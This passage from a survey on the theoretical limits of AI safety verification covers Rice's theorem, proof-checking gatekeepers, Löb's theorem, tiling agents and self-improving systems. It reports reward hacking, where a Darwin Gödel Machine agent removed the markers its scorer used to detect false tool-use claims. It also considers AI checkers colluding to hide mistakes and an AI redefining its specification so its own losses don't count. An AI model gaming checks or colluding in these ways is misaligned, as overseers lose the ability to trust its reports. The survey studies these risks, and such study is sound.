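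Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran the program to the limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. Random programs were much easier to check. In a sample of 2.2 million, 128 steps were enough to expose every unsafe program, leaving out those whose true behaviour could not be established. So the theorem matters most when an adversary writes the programs, which is also when people most want a guarantee.

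Nayebi finds a similar split for corrigibility. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever resist correction, but an efficient randomised procedure can certify safety over a fixed number of steps.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that a guarantee about a system that halts covers only its current version. If the system can rewrite itself, Rice's theorem also applies to how it changes, so no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such a system is therefore no longer general.

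That conclusion is too strong, because it also depends on allowing arbitrary rewrites. The AI behind the shield that keeps a robot's battery from running out could rewrite itself every day without affecting the proof, as long as it cannot rewrite the shield. Gumbau Mezquita classes shields as a sacrifice, and they do limit what the system can do, but the AI behind one can keep learning. A system could also be required to prove that each rewrite is safe before making it, though Löb's theorem complicates a system's proofs about its own successors.

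### Accepting only programs with proofs

The halting argument also applies only to a decider that answers every time. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that, at best, people will have to accept a small rate of error. But a gatekeeper can reject every program it cannot prove safe, as the Rust compiler does, so that it errs only by rejecting safe programs.

Linux already uses such a gatekeeper, called eBPF, for small programs that run inside its kernel. For AI, Melo and colleagues suggest starting with a finite set of components proved to meet a requirement, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Developers could build an unlimited number of systems this way, each with a proof. Pérez-Acle makes the more general point that a gatekeeper only needs a list it can check, which includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program.

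Every such list leaves out some safe programs. Suppose a program searches for a proof, under the gatekeeper's own rules, that the program is safe, and opens the vault if it finds one. If the rules are sound, no such proof exists, because the program would find it and open the vault. So the program searches forever and does no harm, but the gatekeeper can never approve it. Pérez-Acle shows that this program is only slightly longer than the gatekeeper's rules, so even with more rules, the gatekeeper would still be unable to approve a slightly longer safe program.

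Losing this program does no harm, because it does no useful work. A useful program that the gatekeeper rejects can often be repaired. If the rule is "never open the safe", a developer can run the program inside a small interpreter that stops it just before it would open the safe. It is easy to prove that the combination obeys the rule. If the original program was safe, the combination behaves exactly as the original did, so the developer doesn't need to know whether it was safe. For rules of this kind, every safe behaviour can therefore be produced by a program that comes with a proof, even though no checker can recognise every safe program as written.

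The repair works only if the interpreter can detect the forbidden act before it happens. It can detect that a program is about to open a file, but not that the program is about to mislead a reader. It also can't get a useful answer from a program that never answers, although it can return "don't know" at a deadline.

### Safe, trusted and as capable as people

Two more recent theorems seem to threaten even a gatekeeper that is allowed to answer "unknown". Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have all three of these properties:

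- **Safe:** it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know".
- **Trusted:** people accept as an established assumption that it is safe.
- **AGI (artificial general intelligence):** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Let A be a system that judges whether programs always stop. In the simplest version of the proof, A always stops and gives the same output for the same input. Consider a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A outputs "it stops", the program loops forever. Otherwise, the program stops at once.

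If A answered "it stops", it would be wrong, so a safe A never gives that answer. The program therefore stops. People who trust A can use this reasoning to prove that the program stops, but A can never give that answer, so by definition it is not an AGI.

A similar result holds for finite computers. If the time limit is T steps, people have a short proof that a certain program won't stop within the limit, but a safe A cannot confirm this unless it runs for almost T steps itself. Loosening the definition of safety doesn't help much. Panigrahy and Sharan let A give probabilities that may be wrong by up to 0.25. They prove that, if A always stops, there is still a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but for which A gives no answer.

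The weak point is the definition of AGI, because a person would fail it too. Suppose Anna never makes a false claim about programs, and everyone knows it. A program takes as input her answer to whether it will stop, loops forever if she answers yes, and otherwise stops. Her colleague Ben can prove that it stops, but Anna can't say so without making it false. By this definition, Anna lacks general intelligence. If an AGI only had to solve nearly all the problems that people can solve, the contradiction would disappear. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that such a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems, and that looser definitions may be compatible with one another.

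It also helps to let A give a conditional answer, such as "If I never make false claims, this program stops." The program doesn't treat this as "it stops", so the program does stop, and the answer is true. This still counts as a failure under the theorem, but a user who trusts A can conclude that the program stops, which A couldn't say outright.

The definition of safety is also unusual because it covers only false claims. A system that meets it could still do harm by telling the truth, for example by giving someone correct instructions for making a poison.

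### Cases too complex to certify?

The other theorem concerns single outputs, which people can often check directly. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that any fixed sound verifier cannot certify some outputs that obey the rules, because they contain too much information.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the full list can print them. Hasan encodes each case as a string x that contains an input, the AI's output and a policy, and writes P(x) to mean that the output obeys the policy. If P(x) holds for at least a fixed fraction of long strings, some of those strings must have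 high complexity, since there are too few short programs to print them all.

The theorem is that, for any sound verifier, there is a limit above which it can never prove the statement

"P(x), and the complexity of x is greater than n."

To prove this, we can write a program that searches all the verifier's possible proofs until it finds one of a statement of the form "no program shorter than n bits prints x", and then prints x. Suppose that n is a million and that the program takes 10,000 bits, plus about 20 to write down n. If the verifier could prove such a statement, this program of about 10,020 bits would print x. The statement would then be false, so a sound verifier could not have proved it.

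This part is correct and rests on a result about complexity that Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974. But Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case above a given complexity does not follow. The theorem rules out proving two claims together, and only the claim about complexity causes the difficulty.

Suppose a case consists of a million bits of camera noise and a chosen speed of 40 km/h, and the policy is that the speed must not exceed 50 km/h. A verifier can prove compliance by comparing the speed with the limit. It can do this for every compliant case, however complex the noise. It usually can't prove that the noise has no shorter description, but compliance doesn't depend on that. Compliant cases can likewise always be proved compliant under any policy that a program can check by a calculation that always ends.

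For some policies, such as a rule that a program the AI writes must never crash, no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case. This follows from the halting problem. The difficulty does not come from complexity, since the program based on Goldbach's conjecture is only a few lines long.

Hasan's remedy is to attach a proof of compliance to each output. That is sensible, but it wouldn't solve the problem if the conclusion were right. A fixed checker can accept only proofs that its rules allow, so any case it could never certify would have no proof that the checker could accept.

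### What each theorem leaves open

Cryptographic results show that no efficient inspection of a network can find certain planted behaviours. A shield would still enforce its rule on such a network.

| Theorem | Assumption | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecidability of harm (Alfonseca and colleagues) | Any program may be submitted, and it may run forever | A decider that always answers and is always right | Proofs about particular programs, and gatekeepers that reject whatever they cannot prove safe |
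| Rice's theorem | The property depends only on inputs and outputs | An algorithm that decides the property for every program | Properties of a program's text, and proofs about particular programs |
| Cost of checking under a time limit (Pérez-Acle) | A program may contain a copy of the checker | A checker that is always right and always much faster than running the program | Fast checkers that reject some safe programs |
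| Undecidability after self-modification (Gumbau Mezquita) | A system may rewrite itself in any way | An algorithm that always predicts whether safety will survive the next rewrite | Shields that the system cannot rewrite, and rewrites that come with proofs |
| Conflict between safety, trust and AGI (Panigrahy and Sharan) | An AGI must be able to solve every problem that a human provably can | A system with all three properties | Safe, trusted systems that solve nearly all such problems or give conditional answers |
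| Complexity limit (Hasan) | The verifier must prove compliance and high complexity together | Proofs of both claims above a certain complexity | Proofs of compliance alone |
| Cryptographic limits on inspection | The inspector has limited computing power, and standard cryptographic assumptions hold | A method that finds every planted behaviour | Shields, and networks designed to come with proofs |

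## Can a system prove that its own reasoning, or its successor's, is safe?

Suppose an AI may rewrite any part of itself if it first proves that the new version is safe. The proof has to cover everything the new version will do, including any later rewrites, which the new version will also make only after proving them safe. The AI eventually has to reason, "My successor acts only on proofs, so what it does will be safe." Löb's theorem, published in 1955, shows that a formal system cannot justify this step in general, even if the successor uses the same axioms.

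### What a system can prove about its own proofs

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving statements from them. A program can check a proof, and arithmetic can describe what a program does, so "this system proves P" is itself a statement about whole numbers. Logicians write it as □P. Any system that contains the standard axioms of arithmetic, known as Peano arithmetic, can reason about □ in three ways:

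- **Checking.** If the system proves P, it also proves □P, by going through the proof of P line by line.
- **Joining.** The system proves that □(P → Q) and □P together give □Q, because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P combine into a proof of Q.
- **Checking from inside.** The system proves □P → □□P, which means it can prove that checking always works.

In 1931, Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, under which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. A system is consistent if it never proves False, so its consistency can be written as □False → False.

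Martin Löb extended this from False to every statement P. His theorem is that a system proves □P → P only if it proves P. This is surprising because anyone who trusts Peano arithmetic believes, for example, that if it proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true. But Peano arithmetic can prove this implication only if it can prove the conjecture itself.

The proof uses Gödel's technique for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any sentence P, there is a sentence L that means "if this sentence is provable, then P". More exactly, the system proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. Now assume the system proves □P → P.

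1. The system proves L → (□L → P), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By checking, it proves □(L → (□L → P)).
3. By joining, used twice, it proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By checking from inside, it proves □L → □□L. With step 3, this gives □L → □P.
5. We assumed that it proves □P → P. With step 4, this gives □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the system proves L.
7. By checking, it proves □L.
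8. Steps 5 and 7 together give P.

Gödel's theorem is the case in which P is False. If a system proved □False → False, it would prove False and so be inconsistent.

The argument applies to anything that behaves like □, not just to proofs in arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) applies it to the most widely used logic of knowledge, which also has the axiom "if I know P, then P is true". If an agent reasons by this logic and can form sentences about itself, then it knows every statement, including the false ones. The standard logic of belief fails in a similar way, because an agent that believes its own beliefs are consistent ends up believing a contradiction.

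### An agent that wants to build its successor

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out what this means for AI systems that build other AI systems. They were looking for "tiling" agents, which pass on their standards to their successors the way a pattern repeats from tile to tile, and they called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

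Suppose agent A runs a data centre. It may carry out a command only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the command is safe, meaning that it never loses a customer's file. A wants to build B, a faster agent that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Building B is also a command, so A needs a proof that it is safe. The natural argument is:

1. B carries out a command only if T proves that the command is safe.
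2. If T proves that a command is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every command that B carries out is safe.

A can prove line 1 by examining B's program. But line 2 has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem, T can prove it only for commands that T already proves safe.

Suppose disk 7 holds the only copy of a customer's file. If T proved line 2 for the command "wipe disk 7", it would also prove that wiping disk 7 is safe, and A would be allowed to wipe it. But T can presumably also prove from the data centre's records that wiping the disk is unsafe, so T would be inconsistent.

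A also cannot prove that B will never find a proof that wiping disk 7 is safe. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so proving that T fails to prove even one statement would prove that T is consistent, and Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof.

A could still build B if it first proved that every command B might choose is safe. That would defeat the purpose, because A wants B to think of things that A has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore required that an agent be able to trust its successor without predicting exactly what the successor will do. They called this requirement the Vingean principle.

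### Successors with weaker axioms

Löb's theorem limits only a system's trust in itself, so A can trust B if A has more axioms. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can prove line 2 about a successor that uses T, but this successor cannot build another one like itself. Repeating the step from T to T₁ a hundred times gives T₁₀₀, which allows a hundred generations of successors, each with weaker axioms than the last. An AI that started with T₁₀₀₀ and rewrote itself every day would reach T in less than three years.

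Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also constructed endless chains of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of strength, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) recounts. Their parametric approach adds to T a symbol, κ, which stands for an unspecified whole number. The agents prove that they will lose no files for κ steps, rather than that they will never lose one. An extra axiom lets them trust each other's proofs after subtracting 1 from κ. If κ is above 0 and the axioms, including this one, prove a statement about κ, then the statement holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

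A can now justify building B. A proves that its own next step loses no file. B will act only on a proof that it loses none for κ steps, from which A may conclude that B loses none for κ − 1 steps. A's one step and B's κ − 1 steps add up to the κ steps that A had to prove safe. B can argue the same way about its own successor. Löb's theorem does not block this argument because the statement that A accepts is slightly weaker than the one that B proved.

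People outside the system can replace κ with a billion, or any other number, and the guarantee still holds. The agents themselves cannot even prove that κ is above 0, because they would then go back to trusting every statement their axioms prove, including False. Their goals also have to fit the form "for κ steps", which suits "never lose a file" better than "eventually answer every request".

Trust without any such deduction can fail with goals of the second kind. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone eventually presses a button. If it fully trusts its successor, it can prove that the successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press the button itself. The successor reasons the same way about its own successor, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

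In 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a version of the stronger-axioms approach into HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, whose statements can refer to functions and sets as well as numbers. They assumed that there is a set large enough to contain a model of the whole logic, meaning a collection of objects for which all its axioms hold. Everything the logic proves is true in that model. Their software then proves that a given statement means the same inside the model as outside it, and therefore that the statement is true if it is provable.

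The logic cannot prove that such a set exists, so a successor that uses only the plain logic can prove less than its builder. Fallenstein and Kumar extended the method to systems that replace themselves repeatedly, but they had to assume that an infinite series of ever larger sets exists. Most mathematicians who study such sets consider these assumptions consistent, though no proof from weaker axioms can confirm it.

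### Probabilities instead of proofs

An agent that is 99.9% sure its successor is safe doesn't need a proof. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show how an agent that reasons this way could come to trust a successor.

The same year, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues proved that a system can assign probabilities to all statements, including statements about its own probabilities, and can determine those probabilities to any desired precision, but not exactly. Consider the sentence "The system gives this sentence a probability below 50%." If the probability were 40%, the system would give a probability of 100% to the statement that it is below 50%, and therefore to the sentence itself, which contradicts the 40%. If it were 60%, the system would have to give the sentence a probability of 0%, which is also a contradiction.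 So the probability must be exactly 50%, and the system cannot determine whether it is slightly lower. However, no program can calculate these probabilities for every statement.

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements by simulating a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program could follow. The algorithm adjusts prices so that no trader that risks a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time. If shares in "this digit of π is 7" stayed at 30 cents for a long series of distant digits, a trader could profit by selling them, so the price settles near 10 cents long before anyone calculates those digits.

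Such a system learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that the system also comes to trust its future beliefs, provided it considers them only with limited precision. Exact knowledge would cause trouble with a sentence such as "Tomorrow's price for this sentence will be below 50%." If the system learned today that tomorrow's price would be exactly 60%, it would know that the sentence was false, so it could not adopt 60% as its own belief.

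These guarantees hold only in the long run. The system's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the theorems don't specify the day on which its beliefs become reliable. The algorithm is also much too slow to use.

A theory of trust has to cover how an agent chooses actions as well as how it assigns probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies agents that maximize expected utility. It defines an agent as trusting its later self if the agent does not prefer to modify that later self. The paper uses updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to take the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew what situation it would face. It proves that, under five assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. The agent can reach this conclusion without knowing what it will do later.

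Two of the assumptions are very restrictive. Each modification may change only one of the agent's responses and may not lead to further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future action will be, or overestimate it, without knowing which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and concede that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle.

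*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the second assumption. If the agent's estimate is off by at most ε, it will never prefer a modification by more than ε. Complete trust would require the error to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for every modification it might consider. In *coherent care*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Demski reports many ideas for a better theorem but finds it hard to identify an achievable next step.

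Even a perfect theorem of this kind would establish only that an agent keeps its goals, including any harmful ones.

### How Löb's theorem helps programs cooperate

The reasoning that prevents an agent from trusting its successor can also let two programs that don't trust each other cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the usual analysis both defect.

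In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016), the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, searches all proofs of up to k characters for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as FairBot's axioms prove only true statements, no opponent can exploit it.

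When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each seems to be waiting for the other, so it looks as if both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and all of them got it wrong at first. For large enough k, both cooperate:

1. Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy when both can search proofs of up to k characters.
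2. If p(k) has a proof of that length, both programs will find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true.
3. The axioms can prove step 2 for every k at once.
4. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem says that, in this case, the axioms also prove p(k) for every k above some number.

Earlier programs cooperated only with exact copies of themselves, so adding a comment to the code was enough to stop them from cooperating. Critch's result covers any two programs that cooperate when they find such a proof, even if different people wrote them in different languages. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) derives the bounded theorem from a weaker assumption about how long it takes a system to prove that a proof is valid. Developers may not always want this cooperation, since two AI systems meant to check each other could cooperate in covering up mistakes.

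Critch's theorem also shows that the Löbian obstacle remains when agents search only for proofs of limited length. Suppose A could prove that, for every number k, if there is a proof of at most k characters that wiping disk k is safe, then wiping disk k is safe. A would then prove that wiping every disk numbered above some threshold is safe.

For any fixed limit on the length of B's proofs, though, A can prove that it may trust them, in principle by checking every proof B could find. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that consistency up to a given proof length can be proved with much shorter arguments than this, but that they must still get longer as the limit rises. A therefore has to do more work to trust longer proofs from B.

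### Rewriting after a proof or after a test

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a system that may rewrite all of its own code, but only after proving that this is worthwhile:

1. The initial program has two parts, one that works on the task in any ordinary way and one that searches for proofs.
2. Its axioms describe the hardware, the program itself, what it knows about the environment, and the utility it should maximise, including the cost of computing time.
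3. The searcher looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now gives higher expected utility than leaving the old one in place.
4. When it finds such a pair, the machine switches. The new program may replace anything, even the searcher.

If the machine keeps its old program, it also keeps searching for a better one. A proof that it should switch must therefore show that switching now is better than continuing to search, so the machine does not accept a small gain when the expected gain from searching further is larger.

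Schmidhuber accepts that the machine has to ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, and adds that people could not do much about those improvements either. Löb's theorem makes this limit more restrictive than it looks. If a rewrite is valuable only because the new program will make good rewrites later, the machine cannot trust those later rewrites just because the new program will have proved them good. It needs another argument, for example that the new program differs from the old one only in multiplying numbers faster.

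*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a working system that replaces the proofs with tests. It keeps an archive of coding agents built on language models. In each round, it picks some agents, has them modify their own code and tests the modified agents on programming problems. Agents that work go into the archive even if they are not the best, because they may lead to better ones. On SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could not change the process that picked and tested them.

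Passing a test does not guarantee that an agent has improved, because it may have learned to satisfy the test instead. In one experiment, the developers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run their tools. One agent improved its score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such claims.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of gate. No fully automatic gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else, for reasons close to Rice's theorem. A gate that requires proofs from sound axioms never accepts a false improvement, but it misses infinitely many real ones. Proving that a new program is better can require proving that the old one would run forever without giving an answer, and no fixed set of axioms can settle every such case.

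A gate that runs tests with a time limit can recognise every improvement in the test score, but the true score may fall at the same time. Suppose a program can solve ten tasks, all of them too slowly for the test. Each update makes the program fast on one task and leaves it unable to do another:

| Updates so far | Solved in time (test score) | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
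| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Each update raises the test score, so the gate accepts it, but the program ends up able to solve only half the tasks. No program in this example tries to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the tests with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

Test scores are also a weak guide to how well an agent will improve itself later. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two cases with the same starting agent, tests and successful first update, but later modifications can bring further improvement in only one of them.

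*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) finds that when an agent that learns from data modifies itself, general guarantees about its learning are preserved only if the range of models it can become stays limited. Otherwise, the agent may move to models so flexible that they fit its existing data but fail to predict new data.

### Does the obstacle matter?

The Löbian obstacle does not constrain any advanced AI system in use today, because none of them acts only on proofs. An AI that could not prove its successor safe could still build it. Researchers who take the obstacle seriously mostly see it as a sign that something is missing from the theory. If we cannot describe even an idealised agent that has good reason to trust its successor, we don't know what would keep a real AI's goals stable through many rewrites.

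This becomes more pressing as the number of rewrites grows. If an AI modifies itself a billion times and we want at most a 1% chance that any modification corrupts its goals, the union bound requires a chance below one in 100 billion for each. Neither tests nor informal reasoning can support a figure that low. Demski and colleagues add that the same theory could apply to people deciding whether to trust an AI, and to an AI deciding whether to let people modify it.

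One objection is that proofs would not give an agent that much certainty either. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent has to assume probabilities for how its environment behaves before it can prove anything about the environment, so those proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions. This is a good reason not to expect one-in-100-billion guarantees about the outside world. The objection is weaker for statements about the AI's own code, because those axioms describe a machine that people designed.

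A more practical objection is that the AI does not have to trust its successor if something else checks what the successor does. In the data centre, engineers could put a fixed program between the agents and the disks that lets a command through only if it comes with a proof that the command is safe. The engineers believe that T proves only true statements, so they have already accepted line 2 of A's argument, and A doesn't need to prove it. The engineers can then replace A with B without any proof about B.

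*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* proposes something similar, in which the second agent can think but not act, or the AI can rewrite only certain parts of its code. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, a LessWrong post about research on tiling, suggests that an AI could become very powerful while one level of its learning algorithm stayed fixed. They think this might make it easier to prove, or at least to argue, that the AI will end up with desirable properties.

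The proof checker is easy to keep fixed because it is a small program and most mathematicians have worked with essentially the same axioms for about a century. The specification is harder to keep fixed. When the data centre adds a new kind of storage, somebody has to update the definition of "losing a file", and an AI that was free to do this could write a definition under which its own losses don't count. An outside checker therefore makes the Löbian obstacle harmless for rules that people can write down and are willing to maintain. It does not help with an AI that people trust to pursue broad goals, because they have no rule for the checker to enforce. For such an AI, the best available results are probabilistic, and no real system meets their assumptions.

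People will sometimes want to replace the checker too, and some Lean users have begun switching to Claude's con-leche. The proof that con-leche is correct assumes that set theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so a proof in Lean that Lean's rules never lead to a false statement needs an assumption of this kind. People accept the assumption because mathematicians have used set theory for over a hundred years without finding a contradiction in its modern axioms.
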